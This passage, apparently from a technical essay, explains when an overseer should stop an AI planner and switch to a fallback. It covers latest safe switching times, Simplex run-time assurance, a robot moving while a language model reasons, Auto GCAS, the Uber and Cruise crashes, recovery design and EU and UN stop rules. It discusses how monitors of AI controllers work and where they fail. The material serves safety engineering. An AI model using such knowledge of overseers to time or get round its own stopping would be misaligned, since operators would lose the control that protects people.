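For the database, if the engineers know both times exactly and need no margin, the answer is minute 10 − 2 = 8.

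The decision changes abruptly at that moment. Before it, a completion rate just above 5 percent per minute justifies waiting, because a minute without a result loses only 3 units. At minute 8 the planner could still have one more minute, since a repair can begin as late as minute 9. But if no repair turns up in that minute, the database crashes. With a chance h of finding one, waiting is worth

100h − 200(1 − h) − 3.

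At minute 8, waiting is worth more than read-only mode's 40 units only if h, the planner's chance of finishing in the next minute, is above 243/300, or 81 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, letting the planner continue at minute 7 gains 15 units, but waiting at minute 8 is worth −113 units.

The latest safe switching time only limits how long the overseer can wait, and the overseer should often stop waiting much sooner. In the search described earlier, where the planner finds a repair quickly or not at all, the overseer should give up after three minutes, so it never reaches the limit.

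### Faster and slower fallbacks

If the engineers cut the time read-only mode takes from 2 minutes to 1, the latest safe switch moves to minute 9. The planner with a 30 percent chance can then have the ninth minute too. At minute 8, waiting is now worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 − 3 = 55 instead of −113, so the faster switch gains 15 units over imposing the fallback at minute 8. A further speed-up would gain nothing, because a repair that begins after minute 9 fails anyway. A faster fallback can therefore give the planner more time, whereas a more valuable one, as we saw earlier, makes the overseer stop sooner.

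A second fallback can also help, even a poor one. Suppose the engineers can cut off all traffic to the database in 30 seconds, but that outcome is worth only 20. At minute 8, the overseer could let the planner continue for another minute with this option in reserve. The chance of success needed to justify that extra minute falls from 81 percent to about 29 percent.

Slow switches move the last safe moment earlier. If read-only mode usually takes 2 minutes but sometimes takes 4, only a switch by minute 6 is certain to finish in time. Whether the overseer should switch that early depends on how often the slow cases occur. Suppose the planner has a 10 percent chance of finishing in each of minutes 7 and 8. Waiting until minute 8 would add 5.7 units if the fallback were reliable, but with an unreliable fallback it also risks a crash. The gain and the risk balance when about 3 percent of switches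 are slow, so above that rate the overseer should switch at minute 6. If a crash were worth −2,000 instead of −200, that threshold would fall to about a third of a percent.

An operator who wants a guarantee would use minute 6 however rare the slow cases are, while one who maximises expected value would sometimes accept the risk of a later cutoff. Safety engineers mostly design for the guarantee, so they set their margins by the worst plausible case.

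### Computing the moment from the state of the system

A clock time such as minute 8 is right only if the disk fills at the expected rate. Control engineers usually define the last safe moment by the state of the system. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs alongside a simpler, verified one. A decision module leaves the first in control until safety requires a switch to the second. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over there and keep the system in recoverable states. The switch has to happen before the system leaves these states.

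Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat Simplex as one kind of run-time assurance, their name for mechanisms that monitor an unverified controller and override it when necessary. They use the example of a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver could save it. If v is the car's speed, d its distance from the wall and a its strongest braking, it can stop in time only if

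v² ≤ 2ad.

Suppose the brakes can take 5 metres per second off the car's speed every second. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the wall is 40 metres away, the driver can continue for 3 seconds before braking. At 20 metres per second, the car needs all 40 metres, so the driver must brake immediately.

For the database, the corresponding state is free disk space. Say that 10 gigabytes are left and the disk normally fills at 1 gigabyte per minute, so 2 gigabytes fill while the database switches to read-only mode. If a burst of payments could triple the rate, 6 gigabytes could fill during the switch, so the recoverable states are those with at least 6 gigabytes free. The overseer also has to allow for changes between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common way to do this, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast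 the state can change and how long each time step lasts. With a check every 10 seconds, another half a gigabyte could fill between checks, so the overseer should switch at 6.5 gigabytes. In normal traffic, the disk reaches that level after 3½ minutes. Guarding against a possible burst therefore gives the planner 4½ minutes less to think than switching at 2 gigabytes would.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways to find the boundary. In the first, engineers compute a safe region in advance, which makes the check at run time very quick. This may be intractable for complicated systems, and the regions that engineers can compute are often much smaller than the true one. In the second, the software runs a simulation before each step. It predicts the state that the planner's next action would lead to, simulates the fallback from there, and allows the action only if the simulation ends safely.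 This copes better with changing conditions, but the prediction may be less accurate the longer the recovery takes.

The overseer has to check whether the fallback would still work after the planner's next action. An agent about to write a 3-gigabyte backup to the filling disk may have enough space to switch to read-only mode now but too little once the backup is done.

The safety check can also run out of time. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some systems verify whole sequences of commands at runtime and use stored safe sequences if the verification times out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which an unverified program proposes recovery plans. If it fails to find a new plan that passes the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. A language model could in principle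 propose fallbacks this way, if a separate program can verify them.

The main advantage of these methods is that the overseer doesn't have to forecast the planner's progress. The stopping rules in the previous section depended on completion rates, which may be wrong for a new kind of emergency. To find the latest safe time to switch, the overseer only needs to predict how the fallback and its surroundings will behave, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller does. The guarantee doesn't hold if the model of the system is badly wrong, and it doesn't help the overseer decide whether to stop the planner earlier.

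The designers must also decide when the planner may take over again. If it returns as soon as the system is safe, control may switch back and forth between planner and fallback, which can wear out machinery. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a latched system, which stays with the fallback until a separate condition is met, such as a person having investigated the problem.

### Fail-safe motion planning

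Robots and automated vehicles plan repeatedly while moving, and any round of planning may miss its deadline. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), every planned movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. While the robot carries out one plan, it has a fixed time to find the next. If it finds none in that time, it brakes as the old plan specified and stays stopped until it has a new one.

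*Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) calculates how long a safe fallback manoeuvre must remain available. A new plan takes effect only after one planning cycle, and the vehicle must then rely on it for another cycle while it computes the next one. The planner should therefore ensure that a safe manoeuvre remains available for two cycles plus any sensor and control delays, even if the scene develops in the worst way. With a cycle of 0.2 seconds, this is 0.4 seconds plus the delays.

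*The Safety Shell* (2023) calculates a "last safe intervention time", which is very close to the latest safe switch. For each path the vehicle might follow, the software looks for the latest moment at which an emergency response would still keep the predicted risk below a threshold. If no response would, the time is zero and the vehicle must act at once. The result also measures urgency, so the system can identify which of several possible paths leaves the most time.

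Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff use a similar quantity, the time-to-react, in a 2020 method for automated vehicles. Whenever a new plan fails its safety check, the vehicle switches to an emergency manoeuvre it has already verified. Iqbal (2026) explains in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* that their check takes only milliseconds and covers every position that other road users could legally reach. Neither feature carries over to a robot that waits for a language model. The model may think for most of a minute. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second could by then be anywhere within about 70 metres, and a robot that had to avoid all those positions could hardly move.

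### A robot that moves while its language model thinks

Iqbal's method relies on statistics instead of the worst case. A simulated robot follows a route through a building while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interprets a message that may change the route. The message is either a sign closing a corridor or a delivery request whose destination the model has to infer. The robot continues along its old route until what Iqbal calls the staleness deadline, the last moment at which it can switch to braking without coming too close to anyone. If no new route has passed the safety check by then, a clock triggers the braking, so the method needs no limit on how long the model might take.

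To find the deadline, the software tries switching times from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 0.2. For each one, it simulates the robot following its route until that time and then braking. It widens the simulated path to allow for the robot's deviations and draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position, using larger discs for predictions further ahead. The deadline is the latest switching time at which the widened path stays clear of the walls and the discs. If no switching time meets this condition, the robot brakes immediately.

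Simulated data determine the size of both margins. For the discs, Iqbal recorded the worst prediction error in each of many practice scenes and chose a size large enough to cover that error in all but a fraction δ of them. The robot's own margin leaves out a fraction ζ in the same way. In a new situation of the same kind, both margins then hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ζ, which would be 90 percent if each fraction were 5 percent. The guarantee could fail in a real building if pedestrians there behave differently than in the simulations.

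A new route also has to pass the check before the robot adopts it. The robot keeps moving during the check, so the software schedules the change for a fixed delay after the model's answer and checks the route from a range of positions the robot might be in by then. If the check does not finish in time, the old deadline still applies.

Iqbal tested the method in 81,000 simulated missions, using recorded answers from the model. The simulated building had corridors 3 metres wide, two routes to a goal 25 metres away and four pedestrians who never gave way. The model's thinking speed was set to 39 tokens per second, as on a desktop computer, 10, as on an idle robot computer (a Jetson AGX Orin), or 5.9, as on the same robot computer while it also processed camera images. Iqbal ran 1,500 missions for each combination of task, speed and way of choosing how long to think. A way of choosing passed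 only if the results showed convincingly that close calls were below 3 percent, wrong decisions below 5 percent and late arrivals below 10 percent. Ten percent of 1,500 missions is 150, but passing with that level of confidence required about 120 late arrivals or fewer.

Full reasoning reduced wrong decisions about twentyfold overall. The robot entered a closed corridor in 25 percent of the sign missions when the model answered immediately, and in 1 percent when the model reasoned fully. For deliveries, wrong decisions fell from 37 to 2 percent.

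Moving while the model thought also saved time compared with stopping as soon as it began thinking. The largest reduction was on the desktop computer with a limit of 256 tokens, where continuing until the deadline cut late arrivals in the sign missions by 64 percent. That setting probably favoured the method. At 39 tokens per second, 256 tokens take less than 7 seconds, so the answer could often arrive before the robot had to brake. The busy robot computer needed about 45 seconds, far beyond the 10-second limit on switching times, so the robot must have spent much of that wait standing still.

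How much thinking was worthwhile therefore depended on the computer. Full reasoning passed all the tests on the desktop and on the idle robot computer, but made too many missions late on the busy one. There, a fixed limit of 256 tokens passed the tests with signs. For deliveries, the policies that passed set a limit for each message, based partly on how long the robot could continue before braking, and the limit was almost always 640 tokens. Immediate answers failed at every speed.

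The robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while moving, and no policy had more than two close calls in 1,500 missions. But in 23 percent of the 63,000 missions in the main round, a pedestrian walked into the robot after it had stopped. The safety check ignores moments when the robot is at rest, so the guarantee doesn't cover these contacts. The pedestrians did not give way, so the figure is hard to apply to real people, but the contacts show that a robot can reach its fallback in time and still be unsafe afterwards, which the next section discusses.

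Iqbal also ran 600 missions with the robot computer deliberating in real time and controlling a simulated robot. Each row below covers 150 missions.

| Task and token limit | Load on computer | Thinking time | Wrong decisions | Late arrivals | Pedestrian hit stopped robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 256 | Idle | 26.4 s | 9 | 0 | 59 |
| Deliveries, 640 | Idle | 54.4 s | 4 | 1 | 37 |
| Signs, 256 | Busy | 45.0 s | 9 | 3 | 53 |
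| Deliveries, 640 | Busy | 92.5 s | 4 | 2 | 42 |

None of these missions had a close call. Iqbal replayed them offline with recorded answers. In 32 missions, the live run, the replay or both had a failure, and the two runs agreed on all three kinds of failure in 24 of those. Six of the eight disagreements arose because the model's answers differed. The replays were worse at predicting contacts with the stopped robot, which occurred in 32 percent of the live missions. The safety check rejected two to seven times as many new routes in the live runs as in the replays, so the robot stopped more often. An operator who tests an overseer only in simulation could therefore underestimate how often the fallback will be needed.

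### Acting at the last moment

For a robot in a corridor, waiting until the latest safe switch makes sense because moving is useful and braking early gains little. The earlier rule for waiting, h(R − F) > c, gives the same result. If delay does no harm before the latest safe switch and the fallback does not get worse, the loss from delay, c, is zero. The overseer should then wait until that switch if the planner has any chance of producing something better than the fallback.

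The best-known system of this kind is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The pilot corresponds to the planner. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. As the instructor radioed a third command to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

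Its designers put three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an open-source version, explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough to get the system switched off. The system therefore does nothing during landings or aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

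To quantify "do not interfere", the developers measured the time left until the latest safe switch, when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their choices and ratings, the developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, by which point an alert pilot would already have acted. The system therefore has a window of about 1.5 seconds in which it can start a recovery without interfering with the pilot or hitting the ground.

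Such a small window is practical only because the fallback is extremely predictable. An F-16 always recovers by rolling to wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity, and the software compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Slower aircraft cannot climb as steeply, so their versions also consider turning left or right. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach for systems with several possible manoeuvres, in which the system waits until only one is left and uses it just before it is too late. The cruder database fallback served the same purpose at minute 8.

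NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Experts can disagree about what counts as a save. For the F-22, which has a different version of the system, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. These figures show that last-moment recovery can work, but they don't include needless recoveries, which a fair assessment would also have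 to count.

### Acting early

An early switch leaves more room for error but cuts off planners that would have succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, tested an early switch on an AI model that drives a simulated car. A monitor applied the emergency brakes whenever a collision was less than 2 seconds away at the current speeds. Over 16 routes, the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, fell by about a third, from 32.5 to 22.0. The car braked so often for false alarms that it got stuck and ran out of time. The car was no safer either, since its score for avoiding violations fell from 0.75 to 0.66, where 1 means no violations.

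Unlike a latest safe switch, a fixed 2-second limit ignores how long the car needs to stop. If strong braking slows a car by 8 metres per second each second, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 8 metres per second can wait until half a second before it would otherwise hit the obstacle to brake. At 30 metres per second, it has to brake about 1.9 seconds before. A 2-second limit is therefore about right on a motorway but far too early in slow city traffic, even allowing for brake delays.

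The same study also tested a Simplex monitor, which would hand control to a simple rule-based driver if the model's planned path did not match an instruction to turn, or if the car was accelerating without moving. Neither condition occurred in 96 logged runs. Even so, in one set-up, where the model received better descriptions of nearby hazards, adding the monitor lowered the driving score from 40.5 to 35.7.

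Li and colleagues blame a limit on steering and acceleration that the monitor's software applied even when it had detected no problem. With better descriptions, the model swerved more sharply to avoid hazards, and the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the monitor without the limit. We can learn little from the result about when to switch, because no switch took place. It does show that an operator should test an overseer's effects during normal operation too. The car also committed violations that the monitor was not designed to detect, so the lack of alarms did not mean it was driving safely.

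### When confirmation takes the last second

Waiting to avoid false alarms can be fatal if the wait begins after the last moment when switching to the fallback is safe. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms that the automated system was driving, with a human operator in the car.

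According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added this delay, called action suppression, to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. During that second, the system alerted the operator to take over. The operator began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

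The emergency began well before the delay, when the system did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The delay removed the chance to make the impact less severe. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 7 metres per second, or 16 miles per hour, every second, so the lost second mattered. Whether Herzberg would have survived a slower impact is unknown.

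The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. Connecticut Public (2018), citing the preliminary investigation, reported that this was again to reduce erratic behaviour. The designers of Auto GCAS also worried about false alarms, but their system waits while a full recovery is still possible. Uber's delay began when the emergency was detected, regardless of how much time was left.

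Any time spent confirming an alarm or waiting for a person to decide should therefore count as part of the time the fallback takes. If the database overseer waits until it is about to switch before checking that the disk is really filling up, and the check takes a minute, it has to start by minute 7 instead of minute 8. If the engineer on call needs three minutes to read an alert and respond, the alert has to reach them by minute 5 to leave time for read-only mode.

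## What makes a fallback safe

A fallback can begin early enough, work as designed and still end badly. Iqbal's simulated robot sometimes braked in time, but a pedestrian walked into it after it had stopped. The calculations so far do not account for this possibility. They use a value of 40 for read-only mode, regardless of what the planner had already done to the database or how long the database then had to stay in that mode.

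Whether a fallback is safe depends on the state in which it starts and on how long the system must stay where the fallback leaves it. Suppose the fallback starts in state s at time t, and help arrives after a further period H. Engineers could call the fallback safe if

P(harm between t and t + H | s) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest risk they will accept.

A car stopped on a quiet street can meet this condition for a long time, but one stopped on a railway crossing meets it only until the next train. If the train is 40 seconds away and the car needs 8 seconds to roll clear, stopping is harmless for 32 seconds and possibly fatal after that. Risk also grows with waiting time on ordinary roads. If another vehicle has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting the stopped car each minute, the risk is about 1 percent over ten minutes and almost 6 percent over an hour.

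### Six kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A situation that does not get worse by itself | Harm grows with delay |
| Stop | Enough control to stop, and a harmless place to do so | The system stops on a railway crossing or halfway through moving data |
| Hold a stable state | Fuel, disk space or whatever else keeps the state stable | The supply runs out before help arrives |
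| Undo earlier steps | A record of the steps and a way to reverse each one | A step had effects outside the system, or later work depends on it |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is available, informed and has time to act | The person needs longer to understand the problem than the situation allows |
| Use a simpler automatic policy | Working sensors and controls, and a situation the policy can handle | The fault that affected the planner also affects the simpler policy |

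Doing nothing can be unsafe even when it looks cautious. When a program runs out of time, recommending no treatment is a good fallback only for patients whose probability of respiratory failure is below the treatment threshold. Doctors might be able to keep the other patients stable for a while, perhaps with oxygen through a mask.

A fallback that hands control to a person also needs to give the system something safe to do until that person is ready. For example, a database could switch to read-only mode while the on-call engineer reads the alert.

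Designers often prepare several fallbacks and choose between them according to what still works. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless taxis, had such a scheme, according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a tolerable fault could finish its trip and return to base. With a more serious fault, it would pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow down gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

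The last of these fallbacks needs the least from the car but also gives it the least choice about where to stop, so it would be dangerous on a railway crossing. The planner can reduce that danger by not driving onto a crossing until there is room on the other side, as human drivers learn to do.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

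The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for the report that Cruise commissioned. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, later combined the report's several timelines. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) lists the following main events after the impact.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
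| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

After a frontal impact like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, it would move to the outermost lane and stop there. The software used the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand to work out where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly inferred a side impact. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the car's second movement.

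A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the crash. It estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The US road-safety regulator's recall notice, NHTSA (2023), warns that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the car's movement after the crash had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Koopman has no doubt that it made the injuries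 much worse.

A car that stays where it stops can block an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle, so the crash does not show that a car should always stay put. Pulling over may well have been reasonable after the side impact that the software had inferred, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. The choice of fallback relied on the same tracking that had just lost her. A different signal, the mismatch between the wheel speeds, ended the dragging, although the software never detected that someone was trapped. Without that signal, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

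Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff. It moved again after a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected within five seconds of the impact. The value of computation helps explain why such a wait can be worthwhile. Suppose blocking the lane for five seconds loses 1 unit, moving with someone trapped underneath loses 10,000, and the staff would always notice the person. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. After a collision with an unidentified object, it would be hard to rule out a chance that high.

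The manoeuvre may also have sounded safer than it was because its goal is called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that in the industry's standard terminology the phrase means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

### Stopping a software agent halfway

Stopping a software agent halfway through a data migration is like stopping on a railway crossing. Suppose the database agent is moving a 30-gigabyte table of payment records to a second disk, and deletes each row from the first disk once it has copied it. After it has moved 12 gigabytes, the second disk starts to report errors and the overseer stops the agent. Those 12 gigabytes are now only on a disk that may fail. If the payment software reads only the first disk, customers couldn't see many of their old payments in read-only mode, so that mode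 would be worth less than 40.

The overseer could move the rows back and then switch to read-only mode. As before, the first disk started with 10 gigabytes free, and new payments take up 1 gigabyte per minute. The agent spent 4 minutes moving rows, moving them back takes another 4, and the switch takes 2, so the database would become read-only just as the disk filled up. If the agent had worked for 5 minutes before the overseer stopped it, the disk would have filled up before the switch finished.

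Switching the database to read-only mode before returning the rows works much better. No new payments would take up the space that the returning rows need, so the rows would fit even if the agent had been moving them for 8 minutes. Some old payments would be missing from view for a while, but the database would not crash. When time is short, it is often better to stabilize the system first and undo the damage afterwards.

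Engineers can also design an agent's actions so that an interruption does less harm. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. If the agent moves the table in batches of 3 gigabytes and each batch is a transaction, an interruption wastes at most a minute of copying and leaves every row on exactly one disk. A single transaction for the whole table would be simpler to undo, but it would free no space for 10 minutes because the database would have to keep all the old rows until the end, and by then the disk would be full.

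A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state to which the overseer can return. Saving one takes time, and so does repeating the work lost since the last one. If each checkpoint takes time C and interruptions come on average every M, saving a checkpoint at intervals of τ takes up about C/τ of the running time, and repeated work takes up about τ/(2M). The total is smallest when

τ = √(2CM).

If saving a checkpoint takes 5 seconds and interruptions come every 10 minutes on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about 77 seconds. Checkpoints suit an agent that works on its own copy of some files. They are riskier for a live payments database, because restoring an old state would erase payments customers had made since.

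Some actions have a reversible version. Instead of deleting old log files, an agent can move them to a holding folder so that an engineer can retrieve them. But moving them to a folder on the same disk would not free the space the database needs. The agent would have to copy the logs to another disk before deleting the originals, which takes longer.

When an action has already affected the outside world, the only remedy may be a compensating step, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. A refund does not restore the original situation, since the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Compensating steps usually run in reverse order, starting with the most recent action. Each should be safe to repeat, because the recovery may also be interrupted. Compensating steps can also fail. If ten steps each have an independent 98 percent chance of working, all ten work only about 82 percent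 of the time.

#### Testing recovery and using the results

Operators can measure how often recovery works by running the agent on a copy of the system and stopping it at many different points. After each stop, they run the recovery and check conditions such as "every payment appears exactly once". They should keep the results for each stage separate, because recovery may nearly always fail during a few minutes of the work even when the average is good. They also need many tests, because even after 300 recoveries without a failure, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

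An overseer can use these measurements in the stopping rule, which so far has assumed that the fallback will be worth as much in a minute as it is now. Let F be its value now and F′ its value a minute later. Waiting is then worth hR + (1 − h)F′ − c, so it pays if

h(R − F′) > c + (F − F′).

Suppose that after the agent's next few actions, switching to read-only mode would have a 5 percent chance of ending in a crash. The fallback's value would fall from 40 to 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 200 = 28, and the completion rate needed to justify another minute would rise from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

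The higher threshold applies only if the agent makes irreversible changes. If the overseer can block those changes while the agent keeps reading files and comparing options, the fallback stays at 40 and the threshold at 5 percent. The overseer can therefore decide separately whether to let the agent think and whether to let it act.

### Fallbacks that buy time

Some safe actions postpone the deadline without solving the problem. Suppose the engineers can halve the rate at which the database accepts payments. If they do this at minute 6, when 4 gigabytes are left, the disk lasts until minute 14 instead of minute 10, and the latest safe switch moves from minute 8 to minute 12. But if turning customers away raises the loss from 3 to 6 units per minute, the planner needs a completion rate of 10 percent per minute to justify waiting, instead of 5 percent.

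*Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) applies this idea to agents that plan while they move. Planning programs usually choose the faster of two actions that lead to the same place, but the slower one gives the agent more time to plan before it arrives. The paper's example is a driver who slows down to study a map before an important exit.

The benefit of extra planning depends on whether it could change the next decision. Suppose the agent is approaching a junction where one route takes 10 minutes and the other is equally likely to take 4 or 20. Without further planning, it should take the first route, because the second takes 12 minutes on average. If it can find out in time how long the second route takes, it can choose the faster one, and its average journey is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes. Slowing down before the junction to find out is worthwhile if it adds less than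 3 minutes.

Their program, Slo'RTS, estimates this benefit for each action. It represents what it might believe about the later options after planning for the length of the action, and calculates the expected time of whichever option would then look best. For two options with possible times x and y, this is

E = ∫∫ p(x) p(y) min(x, y) dx dy.

A longer action leaves more room for these estimates to change, which can lower E, but the action's own duration counts against it.

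The researchers first tested the program on three artificial choices. It took the fast action when it was confident about the later options or when they were so similar that the choice hardly mattered. It took the slow action when one option was well understood and the other was uncertain but might be much better. On simulated highways with exits that allowed no turning back, Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached the goal sooner than a standard planner that always moved fast. These maps were simple and included the kind of decision the method was designed for. The program also looks only one decision ahead, so it could miss the value of saving time for a later one.

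#### Waiting in place

Sometimes an agent can simply pause. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, by O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, studies when an agent should pause and how much of an unfinished plan it should commit to when it moves. Their program pauses if the expected time saved by a better decision is greater than the length of the pause. They tried several methods on four hand-made mazes. The table gives the total time to reach the goal, including any planning before moving.

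| Maze | Plan everything first | Never pause, commit to whole partial plan | Choose when to pause | Choose how much to commit to | Choose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 4,238 | 241 |
| Wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 441 | 140 |
| Slalom | 177 | 638 | 161 | 4,794 | 161 |
| Uniform grid | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |

Choosing when to pause helped in three mazes and did no harm in the fourth. Planning everything first also worked well in those three, but took about ten times as long as the other methods on the uniform grid, where careful planning offered little benefit. Choosing only how much to commit to was less reliable. It helped in two mazes but made the slalom take more than seven times as long.

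Pausing worked in these tests because nothing changed while the agent paused. In the windy world that Lin and colleagues tested, a pausing agent drifted away from its goal. An overseer should therefore check that a pause leaves the situation unchanged before treating it as a fallback. Slo'RTS applies more widely because it does not require a static world.

### Starting before the plan is complete

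When an agent can neither finish its plan in time nor postpone the deadline, it may have to start acting on an incomplete plan. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated car with a truck reversing towards it. The car should probably move out of the way at once and work out its route later. Similarly, a robot that has to make dinner by a certain time might put water on to boil before it has settled the menu.

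An early step may rule out the best plan. In the researchers' system, once the agent starts an action, the planner has to discard every plan that doesn't begin with it. A mistaken action can therefore make success impossible, rather than just wasting some computation as a mistake in ordinary planning would. Coles and colleagues found that an earlier theoretical model was too optimistic about unfinished plans, and added the value of waiting for more information.

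Exact calculations would take too long, so their planner uses a rough rule. It estimates the agent's chance of meeting the deadline if it starts a particular action now and if it waits. It starts the action only if the first estimate is higher by a set margin. The researchers tried margins of 2.5, 10 and 25 percentage points. With estimates of 60 percent for acting and 52 percent for waiting, the planner would act under the 2.5-point margin and wait under the other two. The planner also had to explore at least ten possible continuations of an action before starting it.

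The researchers compared this planner with an otherwise identical one that had to finish its plan before acting. The test problems came from a factory logistics competition for robots, with teams of one, two or three. The researchers varied the computer's simulated speed to change how much planning could be done before the deadline. On slow computers, the planner that could act early solved many more problems. Its advantage shrank as the computers got faster, and the researchers note that waiting for a complete plan could be better on a fast enough one. In a second set of problems, about office deliveries, almost every version of the planner solved almost every problem, so those tests showed little about when to act.

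The planner treated every action as irreversible, which is often too pessimistic for software. A database agent could start copying a table while still deciding whether to move it, and discard the copy if it found a better repair. It could hold off deleting the original rows until the plan was complete. The margin for starting an action could depend on how hard the action is to undo.

### Legal requirements for a safe stop

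The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or an equivalent control that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state or specify how quickly the system must reach it. On a plain reading, though, a button that merely froze an agent halfway through a risky data migration would not be enough.

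These requirements do not apply yet. A law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 moved their start dates to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The 2026 law also moved machinery to separate rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

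In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, draft Regulation No. 185 on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

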